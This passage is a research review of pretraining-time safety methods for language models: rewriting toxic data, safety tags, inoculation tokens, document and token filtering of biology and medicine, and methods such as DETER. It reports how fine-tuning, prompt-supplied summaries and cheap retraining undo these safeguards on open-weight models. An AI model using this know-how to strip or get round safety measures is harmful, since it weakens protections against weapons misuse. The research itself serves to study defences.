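Four papers from 2026 extend these methods. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to rewrite toxic passages while keeping their meaning. One language model writes the new version. When a word is much more probable under a second, small model trained on hate speech, the software makes the first model less likely to use it. The team fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the rewritten text. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%, but the model's writing became less fluent and more repetitive. The method is meant for pretraining data, but the team tested it only by fine-tuning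 existing models on a rewritten hate-speech dataset.

Pretraining a new model on rewritten data is expensive, so Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's behaviour to existing models in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026). The existing model writes a reply, SafeLM assigns a probability to each possible next token at each step, and training moves the existing model's probabilities towards SafeLM's. After this training, fine-tuning a model the same size as SafeLM on maths raised the success rate of harmful requests by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model that had received only ordinary safety post-training.

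The same study casts some doubt on the claim that SafeLM's safety came without a loss of ability. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four benchmarks, while the model that learned from it averaged 48.2%. On MMLU, SafeLM scored 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the timing experiments, however, the model that never saw rewrites or refusals scored only 4.9% on the maths benchmark, close to SafeLM's 5.3%. Most of the gap between SafeLM and the model that learned from it therefore probably comes from training differences other than the safety data. Still, SafeLM is a weak model, and the results do not show how safety pretraining would affect a strong one.

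*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) argued that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. It used an artificial world of drugs and their effects to show this. A sentence like "drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, while "heart failure can be caused by drug B" answers someone who wants to hurt a person. A small model trained without the second kind of sentence still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attacks, because it could reverse the warnings. Removing the warnings as well stopped nearly all the attacks but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

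Their alternative is to insert a verdict after every hundred words or so of training text. A small classifier labels the passage "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, and an unsafe verdict is followed by a signal to stop writing. Each verdict applies to the text just before it, whereas SafeLM's tags appear at random places and may come before the harmful words. A model of 1.7 billion parameters trained this way recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that saw such verdicts only in post-training. The model can therefore check its own output as it writes, without a special method of generating text.

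This protection depends on the developer controlling the model. Li, Tang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful examples through a company's service. When the company mixed a few safety examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict, 7% of harmful requests succeeded. Without those two measures, which nobody can impose on a downloaded model, 79.5% succeeded.

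*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) introduced token inoculation, which has the same limitation. The method applies control tokens to dangerous biology. During continued pretraining, a special token precedes each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company never gives the public the token. In a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Accuracy on ordinary biology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%, whereas simply training the model to refuse reduced that accuracy to 47.9%.

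Lee and colleagues found that typing the token into a question did not unlock the answers, because the token works only at the start of the model's reply. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use software to stop users from writing there, but anyone who has the weights can insert the token. The method therefore suits company-hosted models but would not keep hazardous knowledge from people who download open-weight ones.

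## Removing documents that contain dangerous technical knowledge

Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before pretraining instead of labelling it. They mainly remove documents relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the most detailed public experiment, filtering out sensitive biology left general ability intact and withstood far more retraining than safeguards added after pretraining. But determined users can overcome filtering. In a study of models trained on proteins instead of text, about $80 of computing restored what filtering had removed.

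### Why open-weight models need it most

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with classifiers, suspend accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It gives up most of this control if it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who download a model can switch off any separate filter, retrain the model until it stops refusing, and keep their copies after the developer withdraws the original.

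Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The framework, a joint project of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available because it is applied before the weights exist.

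### A two-stage filter for biology

Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wrote *Deep Ignorance*. They took their examples of what to remove from WMDP, a public collection of exam questions and scientific papers. WMDP covers "proxy" knowledge, which is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself, so researchers can publish their results. Its biology part includes 24,453 papers on sensitive subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

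The filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A large language model extracted candidate terms from the sensitive papers, and the team kept those that were much less common in general biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point, and the check needs only ordinary text search.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, which reads the remaining documents in pieces. It removes a document if any piece scores above the threshold.

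Almost all the sensitive examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear on the web in other forms. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added the results to the classifier's training examples.

The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the classifier's threshold low, at 0.0105. In a test, the blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. The blocklist's precision on the web was probably much lower. It flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents, while the full filter with a classifier threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94%.

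Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. A developer with enough computing power to train a model therefore needs little more to filter its data this way.

### What the filtered models had learned

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the last 50 billion for mid-training. For the filtered models, it repeated a little of the remaining text so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

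Measuring the models' knowledge was difficult. WMDP's biology test offers four answers per question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. Three other language models scored above 50% without being given the questions. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also ran a version that presents the four options to the model separately. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and picks the most probable. Random guessing scores 25% in both versions.

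| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Sensitive biology, four options shown | Sensitive biology, options not shown | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

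The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On sensitive biology, their scores fell to roughly the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing when the options were shown. The filtered models may have retained some knowledge or learned tricks for multiple-choice tests that the researchers had failed to exclude.

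A filter could also lower scores by removing exam-style text, which would leave the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the team trained two of the models further on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about 2 percentage points, so the gap between the models remained.

In the version that applied both filtering stages to the mid-training data, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, which may be why that version's MMLU score barely dropped.

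The models were weak, even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, and spent the rest of the budget on more filtering experiments. The test also covers only factual knowledge, and building a weapon would require much more.

### Retraining the model or giving it the facts

Durability is the amount of later training needed to restore what a filter removed. The team tested it by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on the sensitive papers that the WMDP exam questions came from. The attack therefore used close to ideal data.

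For comparison, the researchers protected unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes a forbidden subject. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, a small amount of fine-tuning returned the circuit-broken model to the unfiltered model's score. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid the protection, though it taught the filtered models nothing relevant. The filtered models improved when trained on the sensitive papers but still finished noticeably behind the unfiltered model.

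In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more with few extra resources. It argues for filtering on the grounds that good fine-tuning data is scarce. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has yet measured how good an attacker's data has to be.

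The team also tried to make the models harder to retrain by teaching them falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the sensitive papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to mid-training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on sensitive biology. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to exploit clues in the questions.

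Filtering protects much less against someone who supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of sensitive papers and asked them with and without the matching summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the summary, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself.

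Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a summary in the prompt. A company that hosts its own model could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt. If the company gave approved biologists access to a database of sensitive papers, the same filtered model could help them.

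### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered all four kinds of weapons. They tried six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude write some. The prompted Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 on these documents, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task had 0.94. They used the smaller model because running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much.

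Those F1 scores are a poor guide to performance on real web pages. When the team ran the small classifier and the prompted Sonnet in sequence, the filter failed, and a language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude had written.

For the main test, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. Each pair had the same number of training documents, and only one model's data had gone through the filter. Accuracy on harmful WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests, although the results for mathematics were noisy. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33%, measured against the 25% expected from guessing:

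(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The drop is several times the stated error of 0.4 points, so it is probably real, but it amounts to only three more wrong answers per hundred questions. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random from four options, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. This puts k at about 12% before filtering and 8% after, so the filtered model kept two thirds of the little knowledge the unfiltered model had. By the same formula, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* that left MMLU scores almost unchanged cut k from 24% to 12% with the options shown, and from 15% to 2% with the options hidden.

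The Anthropic result is therefore good evidence that filtering can selectively reduce a model's harmful knowledge, but weak evidence that it would make a capable model safe. Chen and colleagues report their threshold but not how much text it removed, so it is unclear whether a broader filter would have worked better. They also leave the durability of the effect to future work.

### Proteins, and the $80 repair

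Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, much as other language models learn from words. Biologists use them to study and design proteins, but someone could misuse them to help design a pathogen, and few have any safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 1.4% of biological models that are not ordinary language models have safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

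The UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained protein language models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

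Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the subject that the filter had removed, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 between the filtered models of those sizes. For non-viral proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally with size.

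The loss was uneven across viral families, however. Retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral proteins. Predictions about mutations hardly changed for some other families. An average can therefore overstate how thorough a filter is.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. On average, performance returned to the unfiltered level, but predictions for other proteins became slightly worse. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, it would cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and $1 to $1.50 for one with 150 million. Larger models cost more because filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered versions, even though they learned faster from each step. Each model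 was trained only once, and all used the same design, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

### Why text and protein models seem to differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers stopped training at different points. *Deep Ignorance* stopped at 300 million tokens, when a gap remained, while Maiwald and colleagues continued until the gap had closed. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so their figures imply that the largest protein model needed roughly a billion tokens to close the gap. Measured in tokens, the protein filter was not obviously less durable than the text filter.

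The attack on the text models was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run would cost about $50. They say that is enough to restore the lost performance, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that a gap remained. Full recovery would therefore probably cost more, but even several times $50 would deter very few people.

A more important difference is the supply of data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding and sorting them in their estimate. For text, finding and sorting the data may be the main obstacle. But the WMDP papers were also published research, so the difficult part was selecting them, which required experts. Someone who obtained a ready-made collection would not need to do that work.

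Differences between the tests may also be part of the explanation. Fine-tuning on viral proteins directly trains a model to predict viral proteins, while a model trained on scientific papers must still apply their contents to exam questions. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

Newer methods try to make retraining harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens, while *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppresses knowledge from medical text during pretraining.

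### Knowledge and tendencies

*Deep Ignorance* provides some of the evidence that filtering does not durably prevent toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. Putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt could also make the models comply.

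The team's explanation, which it presents as speculation, is that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. A model learns a precise technical fact from a few documents, and little else in the corpus can replace them. Tendencies do not depend on such facts. On this view, the idea that models need some bad examples to learn to avoid them applies only to tendencies. The hypothesis fits the evidence, but testing it properly would mean filtering both kinds of material from the same corpus and comparing how much retraining each requires.

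Some results suggest that the hypothesis is too simple. Casper and colleagues collected examples of filtering succeeding and failing, and found that it tends to work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It tends to fail when the target is a model's tendencies, but also when it is a narrower scientific topic. One example is Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, whose developers removed data from dangerous pathogens. Scale AI, which took part in a study of the model, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

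A narrow filter may fail because the model can infer some of the removed knowledge from related material. The protein study found only a small effect of this kind. The filtered models made modest gains on viral proteins, which must have come from training on other proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had learned little about them from the rest of the data.

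Casper and colleagues also cite a negative result from OpenAI, which found its filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models. The result is hard to interpret because, according to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, OpenAI has not described how it filtered the data or how much it removed. The filter may have been poor or too narrow, or the approach itself may be limited. Filtering may be even harder for hacking, where attack and defence use much the same skills.

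### When filtering is worth its cost

Anthropic has since moved away from filtering as a protection against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, wrote on X in 2026 that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects. Making a model truly unhelpful for making such weapons would probably require removing a broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make it much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

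One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied in a forum discussion that this was too little detail to settle the matter. The answer might depend on how Anthropic had built its filter and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology text, a step that prevented most of the side effects in *Deep Ignorance*. The researcher also suggested that a company could avoid the trade-off by pretraining a model on filtered data and offering it to almost everyone. It could then continue training a copy on the removed material and give only registered scientists access to it.

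Another participant argued that even with a perfect filter, a model could still look up dangerous facts, so a developer would still need monitoring or a model that reliably refuses. If those defences work, the filter adds little. This argument is strong when a company hosts its own model, although those defences do fail, and the filter would then help. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or make refusals last.

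Forum readers also objected that a clever enough model could derive dangerous knowledge from ordinary science. They argued that preventing this would require removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model became much less useful in general. The experiments so far provide little evidence about this, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters that struggles with exam questions is unlikely to work out the missing steps of a technical procedure. The risk should grow as models get better at research.

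In the autumn of 2026, Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, expressed concern that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" (O'Brien, 2026). The paper had argued that a model with a search tool would add little to what a person could find by searching. O'Brien now considers this a mistake based on the chatbots of mid-2025. AI agents can do much of the work themselves, and O'Brien, who already knows how to program, gets enormous help from them in running experiments. An agent trained on filtered data, with the right papers in its prompt, could similarly help someone who already has those papers.

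O'Brien still supports open-weight models and thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time. But he wants developers to invest heavily in models that resist both learning dangerous material through fine-tuning and reasoning about it when it is in the prompt. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* could do both at once.

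## Removing tokens instead of whole documents

A document filter keeps or discards each page as a whole, so it loses harmless text on the pages it removes and lets through unwanted sentences on the pages it keeps. Token-level filtering acts on individual words and phrases instead. In experiments with medical text, it reduced what models learned about medicine far more than document filtering did, with a similar loss of ability in other subjects. A little retraining could still restore much of what the models had lost.

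### One sentence in a travel diary

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows no medicine, and the corpus contains this paragraph:

> We took the tram up to the castle on our second day in Lisbon. That night my brother had a fever, and a doctor prescribed amoxicillin for his throat infection. By Thursday he was well enough to eat custard tarts.

Only the middle sentence is about medicine. A document filter would probably judge the paragraph harmless and keep all of it. If the developer does act on it, there are three options:

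| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document removal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole paragraph | The first and last sentences |
| Token replacement | The first and last sentences, with a blank marker in place of each token between them | The first and last sentences |

Loss masking multiplies the penalty for each token by a number m, which is 0 for unwanted tokens and 1 for all others:

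loss = −Σ m(t) × log₂ p(token t | all tokens before t)

Training then doesn't reward the model for predicting "amoxicillin" after "prescribed", but the model can still use the word to predict what comes next. *Rho-1* (2024) had already treated tokens unequally to make training more efficient. It concentrated on the tokens from which a model had the most to learn.

Masking suits toxic language, which a developer may want a model to recognise but not write. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model, already near the end of its pretraining, on another 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Masking the toxic sentences largely avoided the usual trade-off between recognising abuse and producing it. The resulting model recognised toxic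 comments better than one trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, and its output was much less toxic.

The same property is a weakness if the aim is to keep knowledge out. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the model on profiles of invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. But it still answered 20.8% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% for a model that had never seen the profiles. It had linked the facts to names it had not learned to write. In the same way, a model could learn something about a masked technical term from the ordinary words that follow it.

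### Labelling medicine token by token

The main study of filtering tokens to remove knowledge is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published in January 2026. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because even fairly small models learn enough of it to measure. Biology is closely related to medicine, so a model's performance on it shows how much a filter harms neighbouring subjects.

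Medical text was spread throughout the corpus of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, and in 37% of the documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but about half the tokens in those were not medical. Removing those documents would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave medical passages in the rest of the corpus.

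Filtering at this level requires examples in which every medical word is marked, and people rarely label text that finely. Rathi and Radford obtained their labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active on any one token. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic. The researchers used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

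1. One Claude model wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it.
3. They extended the label to any adjacent token on which at least one of the features was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. The label could then cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

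They labelled only a sample of text this way and used 8.2 million of its tokens to train a classifier that takes less compute to run and has 224 million parameters. The classifier reads in both directions, because a later word may show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on test web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, some of which are wrong.

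### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each kind of filtering and measured their loss on medical text. A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into computing. The loss of unfiltered models falls predictably as they get more training computation. For each filtered model, the researchers found how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss:

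compute slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

A slowdown of 10 means that nine tenths of the computation did not improve the model's performance on medicine. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30, and token replacement caused one of more than 7,000.

Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to a model's size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the size. A 7,000-fold difference in computation then corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size, so the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. By the same calculation, the document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

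The slowdown increased with model size because filtered models improved more slowly on medical text as they grew. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern in their protein models. This pattern is encouraging for developers of large models, although 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

Exam results were less dramatic. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the medical section of MMLU and on questions from the US licensing exam. They lost a little ability in biology but none in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

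The researchers also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people had typed into search engines. Filtering made correct answers much rarer, though the paper's figures for the drop are inconsistent, with one caption putting it at up to twentyfold. In one printed example, the models were asked how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer would not want to release a model that answers health questions this way, which is one reason to teach a filtered model to refuse them.

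### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model would seem to need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests normally, then tried new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token replacement refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused everyday requests hardly any more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the distinction between health questions and everyday requests badly, refusing both almost equally often.

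Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. Medical terms are unfamiliar to it, and it can easily learn to use unfamiliarity as a cue to refuse. This would also explain why document filtering did poorly, since it leaves medical words scattered through the remaining pages and so makes the two groups harder to separate. Toxicity is different because most toxic remarks consist of familiar words, and a model has to judge how the writer uses them. That may be why removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it.

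A model should struggle to distinguish topics within a field if they are all equally unfamiliar. In the experiments, small token-filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text about as well as unfiltered models, but were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to discuss strokes while refusing questions about viruses. When a dangerous subject is surrounded by useful ones, the range of topics the filter covers would largely determine the range the model refuses.

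### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested how much the classifier's accuracy matters by randomly flipping some of its labels and training new models of up to 521 million parameters. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Further errors reduced its effectiveness less, since most of the benefit was already gone.

They found a partial remedy in setting the threshold low enough for the classifier to catch nearly all the medical text. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but leaves enough for a large model to learn from. Performance on other subjects still falls, so the developer has to train a larger model to make up for it.

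Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, rather than individual tokens, were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, although the filters based on them fell further behind as the models being trained grew. A stronger classifier trained on a weaker one's labels became more accurate than the weaker one at the token level, but not at the document level. This matters because the labelling models in these experiments were far more capable than the models being trained, and a company training the most capable model in the world would have no more capable model to label its data.

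Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, so a developer who cleans only the later data would lose most of the benefit.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, are less optimistic about imperfect labels. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to filter out the Spanish ones. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the models quickly became better at predicting Spanish.

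Their alternative confines the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model. The developer reserves a small share of the weights, allows text labelled as unwanted to change only those, and sets them to zero after training. The method tolerates missed labels. When Spanish is the unwanted knowledge, for example, the reserved weights soon specialise in it, and unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes those weights too. In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish. After the reserved weights were set to zero, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen just under one million tokens of it.

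The team also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same general ability, this model predicted biology articles less well than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 5% more computation than an unfiltered model to reach that ability. The removal was hardly more durable than filtering. Fine-tuning restored the model's biology after 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for a model trained without biology articles and 92 million for one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. The method has the practical advantage of producing two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

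Both studies treat the text a filter misses as the danger, although they appear to disagree about scale. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They infer this from research on planted text, in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. Rathi and Radford found that larger models cope better with an inaccurate filter, but only if it removes too much instead of too little. They accept that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their experiments cannot show whether that happens.

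### Training against the removed text

Anyone with a model's weights can train it on the material that was filtered out, but token filtering makes this harder than document filtering does. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers from PubMed until each matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Based on their ratios, the token-replacement model needed about nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered model, and the loss-masking model needed about twice as many.

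DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi described in November 2026, reuses the documents that a filter removes. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which held 20% of the corpus's tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most strongly medical quarter of the removed text with the training signal reversed, much as IF-Guide does for toxic tokens. The extra steps increased training compute by about 2%.

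The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. RMU is a post-training method that, like circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi applied it in addition to document filtering. The middle columns give the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model. For biology and medicine, the loss is measured on the correct answers to exam questions.

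| Method | General web text | Biology answers | Medical answers | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER thus required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering. Its advantage over document filtering grew from threefold at 113 million parameters to fourfold at 224 million and more than thirteenfold at 521 million. Token filtering required only about twice as many fine-tuning tokens as document filtering in this study, compared with a ninefold difference in Rathi and Radford's experiment. The two studies used different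 classifiers and model sizes, so the benefit of filtering tokens instead of whole documents remains uncertain.

All these obstacles are tiny in absolute terms. A hundred thousand tokens is about one book, and two million is about twenty. Assuming six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one high-end chip could undo DETER in about a minute. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

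The measure may exaggerate how quickly medical knowledge returns, though. PubMed papers have a distinctive style that even the unfiltered model, trained on web pages, had not fully learned. A little fine-tuning on that style could lower the loss enough to hide gaps in knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, which used exam questions, the filtered models were still behind after 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the loss on medical exam answers, for up to about 16 million tokens of fine-tuning in the largest model. The DETER model stayed behind the document-filtered one throughout, but by the end it was no worse at medicine than the token-filtered one. An attacker therefore seems able to remove DETER's lead over token filtering by fine-tuning for longer.

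Reversed training also makes classifier errors more harmful. When a filter wrongly removes a harmless document, the model only loses the chance to learn from it, but DETER may also train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose the documents for the reversed steps cautiously. In a test, 94% of the documents above their threshold were medical, but about half of all medical documents fell below it. Applying the reversed steps only to medical tokens did somewhat less damage to the models' knowledge of biology but made them easier to retrain.

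To limit the damage to biology, the program kept separate running averages of past updates for the ordinary and reversed steps. Models trained with shared averages still took more fine-tuning to restore than models trained with filtering alone, but they became far worse at predicting biology papers. They also looked much worse at medicine when pretraining ended, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A developer who tested such a model only before fine-tuning would have overestimated its protection.

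## Collecting and preparing domain text

Positive curation requires text from the chosen field. Developers can get some of it from archives such as court databases and medical journals, and they use classifiers to find more across the web. If they find too little, they can turn the documents they have into exercises or have a language model write new text based on them. The general filters described earlier cause problems here because they tend to remove technical and legal writing.

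### Sources and their limits

Law has an unusually good supply of free text. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) brings together about 256 gigabytes of court opinions, statutes, contracts and agency decisions from 35 sources, all of it already public. In finance, much of the best material is private. *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes supplementing web pages with research reports, market feeds and detailed financial statements obtained through partnerships.

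Some fields have very little text. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used 20 textbooks totaling only 7.26 million tokens. Copyright prevents the team from sharing that text. Internal records such as patient notes and company emails raise privacy problems because language models sometimes repeat training text word for word.

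Text also goes out of date. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year of difference between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the test period. The loss was steeper when the test data was newer than the pretraining data. A legal model trained mostly on old rulings could similarly perform worse on recent law.

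### Searching a web crawl

Most of a web crawl is useless for building a domain-specific dataset. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes an enterprise model, reports that adverts, lifestyle news, entertainment and sport made up most of the crawled text its developers sampled. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports that mathematics accounts for less than 1% of Common Crawl. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues searched three French collections for medical pages and kept less than 10% of each.

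The search is still worthwhile, because general web pages contain a lot of specialised knowledge. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile, a mixed public corpus. Without Common Crawl, the largest source, models did 5.9% worse on academic questions, while removing the academic papers did no harm. On biomedical questions, models did 5.8% worse without the medical database PubMed and 4.6% worse without Common Crawl.

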